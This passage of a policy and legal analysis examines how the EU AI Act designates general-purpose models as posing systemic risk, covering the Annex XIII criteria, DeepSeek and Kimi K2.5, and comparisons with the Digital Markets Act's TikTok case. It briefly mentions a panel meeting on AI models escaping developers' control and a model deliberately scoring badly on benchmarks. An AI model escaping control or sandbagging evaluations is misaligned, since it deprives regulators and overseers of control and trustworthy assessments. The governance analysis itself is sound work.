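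The real number of rebuttals may well be zero or close to it. The procedure has existed for only 16 months, and the providers of many older models, who might have the best arguments, may not have to notify until 2027. Mätzler describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative", so some companies may have settled doubts about their models informally instead of filing arguments. A company whose rebuttal succeeded would have little reason to announce it, since it might have had to convince the Commission that its model was well behind the best models.

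## Designating AI models below the compute threshold

No presumption applies to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider then has the same duties as the provider of a model above the threshold. The safeguard clause proposed in 2010 would have given the Commission a similar power over hazardous substances that the Seveso Directive did not cover. There is no public record of the Commission designating any model.

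### What the Commission has to find

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) covers only high-impact capabilities, so it is unclear what an equivalent impact would be. Legislators probably had in mind a model that is somewhat less capable than the leading ones but so widely used that its failures would do comparable damage. However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider of such a model would certainly cite that definition against designation. The Commission has a stronger case for designating a model that performs as well as the leading ones.

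The Commission's power over models whose providers failed to notify it comes from Article 52(1) and works differently.

| | Unnotified model, Article 52(1) | Equivalent model, Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider kept quiet | Trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but performs like the leaders |
| What the Commission relies on | The model already met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) | The criteria in Annex XIII |
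| Has the provider broken a duty? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| When systemic-risk duties begin | When the model met the condition | With the decision |
| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | Not available | Available after six months |

The duty to notify can also apply to a model below the threshold. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and under point (a) a model that has such capabilities legally poses systemic risk whatever its training compute. Its provider then has two weeks to notify. The European Commission supports this reading in its non-binding summary of Article 52, under which providers must notify when a model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". The developer of a very efficient model could therefore break the law by waiting for a designation, but it would have a reasonable defence because no official benchmark shows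 when capabilities become high-impact.

### Own initiative or a qualified alert

The Commission can open a case on its own initiative, and since August 2026 it has had more ways to learn of possible cases. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), people who work with model providers can report suspected violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel.

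The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, can also prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51.

Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, while Article 51(1)(b) refers to qualified alerts in general. On a strict reading, an alert that a small model is as capable as the leading models would not be enough to start a designation. This matters little in practice, because the Commission can still act on its own initiative after reading the alert.

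The details of the procedure are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Panel members prepare an alert, either on request or because they choose to. It must include the relevant facts, the reasons and a contact point at the provider.
2. A simple majority of all members has to approve it. On a panel of 60, that is 31.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first.
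4. The office either closes the alert or takes further steps. It can request information from the provider, evaluate the model or ask the provider for corrective measures. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Designation is not among the steps the regulation lists, so the two-week limit does not apply to it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) nevertheless treats designation as a possible result of an alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a passage of the Act's preamble under which alerts should lead to "follow-ups, such as investigations".

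The panel may have trouble getting evidence. If it wants confidential data from a provider, a third of its members (20 of 60) must authorise the request, and the AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Even if the Office agrees, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the data. If 31 members voted for an alert, at least 28 of them would be relying on what those three could tell them.

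### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The copy of *Annex XIII* published by Mätzler's firm, Prighter, contains the criteria on size and training, and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces those on capability and use.

| Criterion | What it covers | Usefulness for a model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | How many adjustable numbers the model has | Limited, because training compute already reflects it |
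| (b) Training data | Quality or size, for example in tokens | Quality is informative, but hard to measure |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or estimates of cost, time or energy | Usually counts against designation |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text, images, biological sequences and so on, with state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Helps with specialised dangers, such as biology |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Tasks the model can do without more training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability, tools | The most direct evidence of capability |
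| (f) Reach among businesses | High impact on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Relevant to impact, not to capability |
| (g) End users | Number registered | Relevant to impact, but with no figure attached |

Considering a model's parameters, data size and compute largely repeats the threshold test, because a model trained with relatively little compute must be fairly small, or have been trained on fairly little data, or both. The case for designating a model below the threshold will therefore normally depend on its benchmark results, its types of input and output, and its number of users.

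The annex does not weight the criteria. According to recital 111, the decision should be based on an "overall assessment" of them. In an answer about AI agents, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". That suggests the Commission would designate a model that does well on criterion (e) even if it were unremarkable on most of the others. The Commission can also specify and update the criteria by delegated act, but does not appear to have done so.

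The figure of 10,000 business users is the only number in the annex, and it is low. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a provider reaches it with about one in 3,000 of them as users. A model that reaches it is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach, but this is only one of seven considerations and does not by itself make the model systemic. A widely used model could easily pass 10,000 and still be far less capable than the leading models.

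It is also unclear which users count. Under the annex, the presumption depends, roughly, on whether the provider "has made available" the model to enough registered business users, but the annex does not specify with whom they must be registered. Suppose a provider has 8,000 business customers in the EU, and a cloud company offers the same model to another 5,000. If the cloud company's customers count, the total is 13,000 and the presumption applies. For a model that anyone can download, the number of registered users may be close to zero even if many businesses run it.

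### Burden of proof, hearing and court review

The Commission has to justify a designation. The model with mixed benchmark results described in the first section stays classified because its provider bears the burden of proof. If a more efficient developer had built an equally capable model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have to show that the model matches the most advanced models in capability or impact, and the same mixed results might not be enough. The burden shifts to the provider only on the question of market impact, and only once the provider has 10,000 business users.

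EU law gives providers a right to a hearing before designation, although Article 52 does not provide for one. Article 94 of the Act extends to model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, including a statement of the exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to comment. Article 94 is in the chapter on enforcement, so it may not cover classification. This probably matters little, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before any individual measure that would adversely affect a person or company.

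A provider can challenge the designation in the General Court within about two months. The judges check whether the Commission's facts are accurate and complete and whether they support its conclusion, but they give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions. Because the seven criteria are unweighted, a provider would struggle to show that the Commission balanced them wrongly. It would be more likely to succeed by disputing a particular fact, such as a user count or the result of a badly run benchmark. The provider's duties continue during the case unless the court suspends them.

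### Reassessment after six months

Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed since the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account, but it does not have to reassess the model, and it has no deadline. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

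If the Commission designated a model on 1 February 2027, for example, the provider could first ask for reassessment on 1 August. If the Commission reassessed the model and upheld its decision on 1 December, the provider could next ask on 1 June 2028.

A mistake in the original decision is not a new reason for reassessment, since it did not arise afterwards. The provider has to challenge it in court, and the deadline for doing so passes about four months before the provider can request reassessment.

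Progress by competitors would probably count as a new reason. The Commission designates a model because it is equivalent to the most advanced ones, and after a year that may no longer be true. A fall in the number of users could also count if the decision relied on impact. The provider of a small designated model can therefore ask the Commission to remove it from the systemic-risk class when it becomes obsolete, while the provider of the ageing chatbot from the previous section has no such procedure.

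### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example of a model that the threshold missed is now historical. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and the approximation for training compute uses the active number. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

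6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute was a third of the threshold. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, judged that the model did reasonably well on standard benchmarks in mathematics, programming and text comprehension, though not as well as the most advanced models. Bruegel considered this quite an achievement for a company with limited access to the best Nvidia chips. By itself, the model would have been a borderline case for designation.

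DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, built on V3 and released in January 2025, came closer to the leading models and caused more alarm. European officials told the American think tank CSIS that regulators feared a "race to the bottom", in which companies would cut corners on safety to release similar small models quickly (CSIS, *DeepSeek*).

The Commission could not have designated either model at the time, because the rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. By then, newer reasoning models had overtaken the original versions of both.

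### Kimi K2.5 under the Annex XIII criteria

Kimi K2.5 is a more recent example. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released it in January 2026 and let anyone download its parameters. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, with about a trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more, a mixture of text and images, to make K2.5. Together that gives

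6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

or 59% of the threshold. The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It also leaves out any compute that Moonshot used to generate synthetic training data. These would have to add 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 70% as much again, to bring the model to the threshold. That seems unlikely but is not impossible, since developers have been spending much more on reinforcement learning.

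| Criterion | What Moonshot has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | About 1 trillion, 32 billion active | Whether the annex means total or active parameters |
| (b) Training data | About 30.5 trillion tokens | Sources and quality of much of the data |
| (c) Training compute | Enough to estimate 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Reinforcement learning, synthetic data, total cost and energy |
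| (d) Inputs and outputs | Takes text, images and video, and produces text | Official thresholds for each type |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | High scores in programming and web research; can direct up to 100 copies of itself on one task | Independent tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons |
| (f) Reach among businesses | No EU figure | Registered business users in the EU, and whether customers of other hosts count |
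| (g) End users | No EU figure | Registered end users in the EU |

In January 2026 the Commission would have had a reasonable case for designating Kimi K2.5 under criterion (e). Moonshot reported that the model solved 76.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. Kimi K2.5 can also split a long task among many copies of itself and carry out more than a thousand steps with tools, which probably counts as autonomy and scalability under the annex. But Kimi K2.5's scores came from Moonshot itself, and a model can do well on programming tests without matching the leading models on other tasks.

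By December 2026, the case for designating Kimi K2.5 on capability is weak, because the Act compares capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and newer models, including Moonshot's own, are far more capable. A designation now would probably have to rely on impact, for which public evidence is missing. The AI Office could obtain much of this evidence with a request for information, although Moonshot may not know how many European businesses run downloaded copies.

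A designation a year after release may therefore fail even if an earlier one would have succeeded. A late designation would also help less with a model like this one, because Moonshot could assess risks and report incidents but could not recall copies already released or add safeguards to them.

### Closing a gap or creating uncertainty

One argument for designation is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Inside the EU’s headache to designate AI models ‘with systemic risk’*, reported that reinforcement learning and more efficient training were undermining the compute threshold before the rules took effect. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also pointed to distillation, which can keep a very capable model far below the threshold because the parent model's compute does not count.

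Without designation, a company could also avoid the systemic-risk duties by planning its training to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, with no loss of quality that a customer would notice.

Designation would matter even more if the Commission raised the threshold, as some in the industry want. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer fall under the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate it to keep it in the systemic-risk class. The Commission could reasonably raise the threshold only if it was confident it could designate the exceptions quickly.

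The drawback is that a developer below the threshold can't tell whether its model will be designated. It can estimate its compute in advance, but it has to guess how the Commission will combine the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects litigation over the simpler question of which models are general-purpose, and the criteria for designation are at least as open to dispute.

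Vague criteria are a problem for the regulator too. Martino Lena writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that even the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria and internal knowledge. To show that a small model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, the Commission needs comparable test results for both. If each company chooses its own tests and when to stop testing, the results may not be comparable.

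Uncertainty about Annex XIII does developers limited harm, because under Article 51(1)(b) the extra duties begin only when the Commission designates a model, so a developer that guesses wrong has not broken the law. Uncertainty about the duty to notify under Article 52(1) is more serious, since a developer can breach that duty without any Commission decision. Official benchmarks for high-impact capabilities would reduce both uncertainties, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission add them by delegated act. Developers could try to keep their models just below the benchmark scores, but a model that deliberately scores badly is harder to sell than one trained with slightly less compute.

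### Research, alerts and designations so far

The European Commission asked outside experts to research what such benchmarks might look like, and its Joint Research Centre released six of their studies in October 2025. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, another examines safety benchmarks as evidence of systemic risk, and a third considers reach as a criterion. The others deal with compute thresholds, categories of general-purpose models and modified models. The Commission has not turned any of them into a binding test.

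Someone quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons responded to the DeepSeek problem by saying that the threshold should change over time, that benchmarks should supplement it, and that the AI Office can meanwhile designate models for their capabilities. The threshold has not been changed and benchmarks have not been added, so for now the AI Office has to rely on designation.

For most of the period since August 2025, the Commission could act only on its own initiative because the scientific panel did not yet exist. The Commission took applications for the panel from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to the Commission, the members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about AI models escaping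 their developers' control.

The panel's work so far has mostly concerned companies that the compute threshold already covers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents. On 23 November the panel discussed its initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Better evaluations would help identify capable small models. However, the announcement does not list classification as a separate subject, although advising on it is one of the panel's main tasks.

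No qualified alert is public. This is weak evidence that the panel has sent none, because it sends alerts through a secure interface and they can contain trade secrets. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but it is unclear whether an alert counts as either. If the AI Office closed an alert after two weeks, outsiders might never learn of it.

The evidence on designations is somewhat better, and the Commission has probably made none. It has published no designation decision, and its announcement about the start of enforcement named no designated model. There is no known court challenge to a designation, which a provider could have brought, and no known public call to designate a particular model below the threshold. Some doubt remains, mainly because the list of systemic-risk models under Article 52(6), which should include any designated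 models, is missing.

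## A rebuttal clause with a track record: the Digital Markets Act

Nobody is known to have used the AI Act's rebuttal clause, but companies have been using an older one with nearly the same wording since 2023. The older clause is in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates very large online platforms. Companies have invoked it for at least 13 services and succeeded with 12. The exception was TikTok, whose owner ByteDance took the Commission to court and lost.

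### Who counts as a gatekeeper

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms businesses can hardly avoid using to reach customers. It covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, browsers, operating systems and messaging. Gatekeepers must, for instance, let users install rival app stores and may not rank their own products above competitors'. According to the European Commission (2026), seven companies were gatekeepers at the end of 2025, with 23 services between them.

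Article 3 sets three requirements, and the law presumes each of them from numbers.

| Requirement in Article 3(1) | Threshold in Article 3(2) |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway for businesses to reach end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
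| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

The figure of 10,000 business users also appears in Annex XIII of the AI Act. A company can work out its user numbers for itself, as it can its training compute, but user numbers are closer to what the law is about. Having 45 million users makes a social network a way to reach a lot of people, while training compute only suggests what a model might be able to do.

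### The two clauses side by side

| | Digital Markets Act, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| When to argue | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| What to submit | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" |
| How often it should succeed | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| Grounds | "due to the circumstances in which the relevant core platform service operates" | "due to its specific characteristics" |
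| What to disprove | The requirements in Article 3(1) | Systemic risk |
| When the Commission may reject | The arguments "do not manifestly call into question" the presumptions | The arguments are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk |
| Further investigation | Market investigation | None |

The largest difference is in how the Commission can reject an argument. Under the Digital Markets Act, it can reject without further examination any arguments that "do not manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If the arguments do manifestly call them into question, it may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. In practice, the Commission also releases some services without an investigation. ByteDance pointed out in court that other decisions had reserved this for arguments that "clearly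 and comprehensively" show that a requirement is not met.

The AI Act contains neither the word "manifestly" nor an investigation stage. The Commission's guidelines added the word and made it part of the test for a final decision. An AI provider that meets the test has therefore presumably rebutted the presumption, whereas a platform that meets it may only get an investigation. However, Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk, and a court could decide that calling the presumption into question is not enough.

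The timetables also differ. When Apple notified two services in November 2025, the Commission had 45 working days to decide, and Apple would have had six months to comply after a designation (European Commission, *Commission receives notifications from Apple under the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). A platform has no new duties while the Commission considers its arguments, whereas under the AI Act a provider has to comply throughout and the Commission has no deadline for deciding.

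### Thirteen attempts

| Decision | Service | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Gmail | Alphabet | Accepted at once |
| September 2023 | Outlook.com | Microsoft | Accepted at once |
| September 2023 | Samsung's browser | Samsung | Accepted at once |
| September 2023 | TikTok | ByteDance | Rejected without an investigation |
| February 2024 | iMessage | Apple | Accepted after an investigation |
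| February 2024 | Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | Accepted after an investigation |
| May 2024 | X Ads | X | Accepted at once |
| May 2024 | TikTok Ads | ByteDance | Accepted at once |
| October 2024 | X | X | Accepted after an investigation |
| February 2026 | Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Apple | Accepted at once |

In total, the Commission released seven services immediately and five after an investigation, and rejected one rebuttal. It has also designated 23 services because they met the thresholds, 22 in September 2023 and Booking.com in May 2024. So about a third of the 35 services known to have met the thresholds avoided designation, a large share for a clause that applies "exceptionally".

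A company's chances are worse than 12 in 13 suggests. Companies mostly made the argument when it was promising, and Alphabet, for example, had no reason to argue that Google Search is unimportant. The number of rejections may also be higher than the known count, because the Commission announces the services it releases, but when it designates a service, the failed argument may appear only in the full decision.

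The successful arguments have mostly concerned the second requirement, that the service is an important gateway. This works for email because a business can write to a Gmail address from any other provider. For Bing and Edge, Microsoft argued from size, submitting data showing that Bing had 3.6% of search engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. Those figures helped Microsoft obtain an investigation and, five months later, a decision not to designate either service.

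Apple's case went faster. Apple notified the Commission about Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025, and ten weeks later the Commission decided not to designate either (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). It found that relatively few people in the EU use Apple Maps and that Apple Ads is very small in online advertising. The full decision followed in March, and MLex's *Apple's ads and maps businesses avoid EU designation as gatekeeper services* (2026) describes the outcome as a successful rebuttal.

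The thresholds help explain why so many services qualified and then escaped designation. The financial threshold applies to the whole company, so every Apple or Microsoft product meets it. The user threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, which a second-rate product can reach if it comes preinstalled on enough devices. The law is over-inclusive for such products, and Article 3(5) corrects this fairly often.

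The Commission can also lift a gatekeeper designation later. In April 2025 it did so for Facebook Marketplace, which had fallen below 10,000 business users. The AI Act has no similar provision for an ageing model above the compute threshold.

### iPadOS and the cloud

Under Article 3(8), the Commission must designate a company as a gatekeeper if it meets all three requirements but misses a threshold. The Commission must first carry out a market investigation, which it aims to finish within 12 months. Like Annex XIII, Article 3(8) lists seven kinds of evidence, but these concern market position, such as network effects or how hard it is for users to switch. A company below the thresholds has to meet the same requirements as any other gatekeeper, whereas the AI Act asks for "equivalent" capabilities or impact and does not require an investigation.

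The Commission used this power in April 2024 to designate iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, after an investigation of almost eight months. iPadOS had 11 times the threshold number of business users, or about 110,000. It fell just short of the threshold for end users, and the Commission expected that number to rise. The Commission also found that Apple's customers were unlikely to switch to another tablet and that app developers needed to reach those customers. Because iPadOS was so close to the end-user threshold, the case is weak evidence that the Commission would designate something far below a threshold.

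In November 2025 the Commission opened two cloud computing investigations under Article 3(8), into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Both are very large businesses that do not meet the thresholds. User counts are a poor measure for cloud providers, because their customers are mostly other companies, and the people who use those companies' websites may never know whose servers they are on. The Commission aimed to finish in about 12 months, but it is unclear whether it did.

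### The TikTok ruling

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and received its designation on 5 September. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold, and ByteDance was worth well over €75 billion. ByteDance's main arguments were these:

- Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and most of its market value came from China.
- TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, many of its users also used rival platforms, and it had no wider family of products to lock them in.
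- It was a challenger, and Meta and Alphabet had successfully copied it with Reels and Shorts.

In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court rejected all of ByteDance's arguments against being designated a gatekeeper. It found that ByteDance could spend money earned in China on expanding in Europe, and that TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years and kept growing after they copied it. The court also held that a company that starts as a challenger can become a gatekeeper.

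The burden of proof was easy to settle because the preamble to the Digital Markets Act places it on the company. Verfassungsblog (2024) called this a reversal of the burden, since the company has to disprove the presumptions once the Commission has shown that they apply.

The standard of proof was more contested. ByteDance argued that "doubts" or "prima facie" evidence should be enough to open an investigation. The General Court held that, because of the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", a company must present arguments that cast doubt on a presumption with "a high degree of plausibility". The company does not have to rebut the presumption conclusively at this stage, which the judges said would be too strict a requirement.

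The court was more generous about the kind of evidence, allowing arguments that are not numerical so long as they relate directly to a presumption. It also held that the preamble's list of relevant evidence is not exhaustive. If it were, a company could contest its "entrenched and durable" position only with the number of years above the threshold, which is what created the presumption. The law does exclude economic arguments about market definition or efficiencies. The court also let the Commission disregard ByteDance's argument that designation would burden a challenger and so defeat the purpose of the law, because it did not address any of the three presumptions.

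Presenting evidence late hurt ByteDance most clearly on the question of size. It told the court that, by its calculation, TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms, a share that seems closer to Bing's. The judges refused to consider this calculation because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. A company can bring new material to court only to answer a point in the decision on which it had no chance to comment. The judges also found the comparison flawed because it included YouTube, which belongs to a different category of service.

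The Commission had wrongly dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover and advertising figures as irrelevant, and had never told the company that it believed ByteDance had a family of connected products of its own. These mistakes did not help ByteDance, because the Commission had other sufficient reasons for its decision. The court also refused to treat the decision on Bing and Edge as a precedent, because the Commission has to judge each case individually and ByteDance had not shown that its situation was comparable to Microsoft's.

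### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. It was the first challenge to a gatekeeper designation to reach that court, according to Reuters' *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (2026). Courthouse News reported that ByteDance accused the Commission of using the presumptions so aggressively that a law meant for entrenched giants also applied to fast-growing challengers. The Commission replied that the law was meant to stop platforms before they became untouchable.

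Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended on 15 October that it dismiss the appeal. The non-binding opinion covers only part of the appeal, and the court has not yet ruled.

Schrepel (2026) analyses the opinion in detail in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which he took to mean that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" "unfortunate". Under the law, the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company meets the standard, but on his reading it cannot reject the company's arguments without one.

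Schrepel objects that this reverses ordinary competition law, in which the authority must prove that a company abused its power and the company can bring new evidence to court. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the TikTok ruling. A judge deciding an AI case would have very little guidance beyond that ruling.

### How far the ruling carries over to AI models

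Because the AI Act shares wording with the Digital Markets Act, a court would almost certainly place the burden of proof on the AI provider. It would probably reject general complaints about the law, such as the claim that regulation puts European developers at a disadvantage. It would also have good reason to accept evidence that is not about compute, as the judges in the Digital Markets Act case accepted evidence that was not about user numbers. Otherwise, a provider that had counted its operations correctly could never rebut the AI Act's presumption.

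The standard of proof is less certain. The General Court relied on "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together, but the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". Legislators adopted the AI Act two years after the Digital Markets Act and copied most of the clause, so a provider could argue that they left "manifestly" out on purpose and that non-binding guidelines cannot put it back. That argument gets stronger if the Court of Justice shares Biondi's reservations about "exceptionally". The Commission could answer that Article 52 has no investigation stage, so the arguments filed at the start have to be strong enough to justify a final decision.

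The rule against late evidence may suit the AI Act poorly. The judges justified it partly by the need to designate gatekeepers quickly, and they refused to apply more lenient rulings on competition law and state aid because those concerned different legal frameworks. An AI provider could likewise argue that the TikTok ruling concerns a different legal framework from the AI Act. The rule would also hurt a provider whose model has not yet been trained more than it hurt ByteDance, which already had its users when it notified the Commission.

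It is also unclear whether judges should read a safety law as strictly as a law about market power. If the Commission was wrong to exempt X, some businesses may get worse terms for a few years, and the Commission can designate X later. If it wrongly exempts a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, it can't undo the damage. EU courts let authorities act against risks to health before the science is settled, if the risk is more than hypothetical, and the Commission would surely cite that case law to support a high standard.

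But the argument from precaution depends on the model being dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Training compute is also weaker evidence of danger than user numbers are of a platform's importance. TikTok's 125 million users were good evidence that it was an important gateway, and the judges relied on how far it exceeded the threshold. A model trained with twice the threshold compute may be far behind the frontier by the time it is released. Judges who consider this difference would have a reason to be more lenient with AI providers, at least while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP.

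The choice between a strict and a lenient reading probably matters little for a model as far behind the leaders as Bing was behind Google. It matters more for a model in TikTok's position, smaller than the leaders but still comparable to them. With platforms, the Commission could distinguish the two cases by counting users, but benchmarks provide no equivalent measure. A model that scores 60% where the best one scores 80% is not three quarters as capable, and the 20-point gap may reflect dangerous capabilities or trivial ones.

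## Why exceptions are rarely sought or granted

Large platforms have often used the rebuttal clause in the Digital Markets Act, but nobody is publicly known to have used Article 4 of the Seveso III Directive or Article 52(2) of the AI Act. Article 52(2) copies most of the Digital Markets Act clause, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference. There are five plausible explanations, and outsiders could eventually check each of them.

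| Explanation for low use | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is well placed | Tests find that nearly everything above it is dangerous | Tests find many harmless cases above it |
| The proof is too hard | Well-prepared cases fail, or applicants give up halfway | Ordinary cases succeed |
| The gain is too small | Only applicants with unusually high costs come forward | Applicants with high costs stay away too |
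| AI Act enforcement is too recent | Rebuttals appear around August 2027, when older models must comply | There are still none in 2028 |
| Other routes are easier | Companies apply once the other routes close | The other routes close and nobody applies |

### A well-placed threshold

Few providers would have grounds for a rebuttal if 10^25 FLOP separated dangerous models from harmless ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists that separation among the unverified assumptions behind the AI Act. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues doubt that the threshold separates models this way. They conclude that it captures too many, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk.

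The platform record also counts against this explanation. About a third of the services above the platform thresholds avoided designation, even though user numbers are a better proxy than training compute. One would therefore expect more exceptions under the AI Act, not fewer.

The explanation is more believable for Seveso because Annex I already sets individual tonnage thresholds for many substances. When the Commission estimated the cost of its plans in 2010, it assumed that 20 harmless substances would enter the directive through reclassification. The 2024 revision of CLP classifications brought in only one new substance, massive lead. A proper test would check whether each substance that has entered since 2015 could cause a major accident.

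### Proof that something cannot happen

Exceptions under Article 4 are probably rare mainly because the case for them is hard to prove. In the earlier example, one small lake was enough to defeat the case for the dense pellets. A government's experts can see such a weakness before they write the justification, so the strict test may lead governments to drop cases before notifying them, leaving no refusal on record. The explanation is therefore hard to confirm from published decisions. Interviews with national regulators about cases they considered and dropped would be better evidence.

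An AI provider has an easier task if its model is well behind the most advanced ones, because it can submit benchmark scores and doesn't have to imagine every possible accident. Timing is a bigger problem, because the arguments may be due before the model exists. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could then compare the planned design with existing models.

The European Commission's published answers to common questions have since made the deadline look less prohibitive than it does in Article 52 alone. The Commission may consider new information that a provider sends after notification, and its decision may set conditions for a later reassessment. It has not promised to do either, but these options could let a provider file a forecast first and send the real scores when training ends.

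The burden of proof may well deter a provider whose model is close to the frontier, but it does not explain why the provider of a plainly mediocre model would not seek an exception.

### What an applicant would gain

A single chemical site would save little money from an exception. Suppose the toxicity data and accident modelling for an Article 4 file cost €200,000, an invented but modest figure. A lower-tier lead merchant that saved €5,000 a year in administrative costs, the Commission's 2010 estimate, would need 40 years to recover that, even if its government agreed to notify the Commission.

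If fifty such merchants shared the cost, they could recover it in less than a year. But an exclusion would apply to every site in the EU, including those of competitors who had paid nothing, so each merchant would prefer somebody else to pay. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem, and metals associations argued at length over the classification of lead. Small gains therefore better explain why individual operators don't seek exclusions than why whole industries don't.

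Published figures for AI are less helpful. According to the Commission's December 2024 questions and answers, training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If the systemic-risk duties cost €2 million a year (again an invented figure), that would be 4% of a €50 million training budget. The extra cost would be even lower for a company that also sells a frontier model, because it already employs evaluators and has procedures for reporting incidents.

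Most of the relevant providers have also signed the voluntary code of practice on these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A company that has built its procedures around the code saves little when one of its models leaves the systemic-risk class.

Preparing a rebuttal should not be very expensive, since the developer needs most of the technical information anyway. Delay and embarrassment are larger deterrents. The duties continue in the meantime, and a company that advertises its model as state of the art would have to argue the opposite to its regulator. Microsoft did tell the Commission how small Bing was, but it had more to gain, because gatekeepers may have to change how their products work and admit rivals, which can cost them revenue.

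Companies with a single model slightly above the threshold probably have the most to gain from an exception, especially if the model is open-source. If even they do not apply, small gains cannot be the main reason companies rarely seek exceptions.

### Only four months of enforcement

The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August, but it prefers to hold technical discussions with providers first and to use its formal powers only if those discussions are not enough. A provider can use these discussions to raise doubts about a model's classification without filing anything like a rebuttal.

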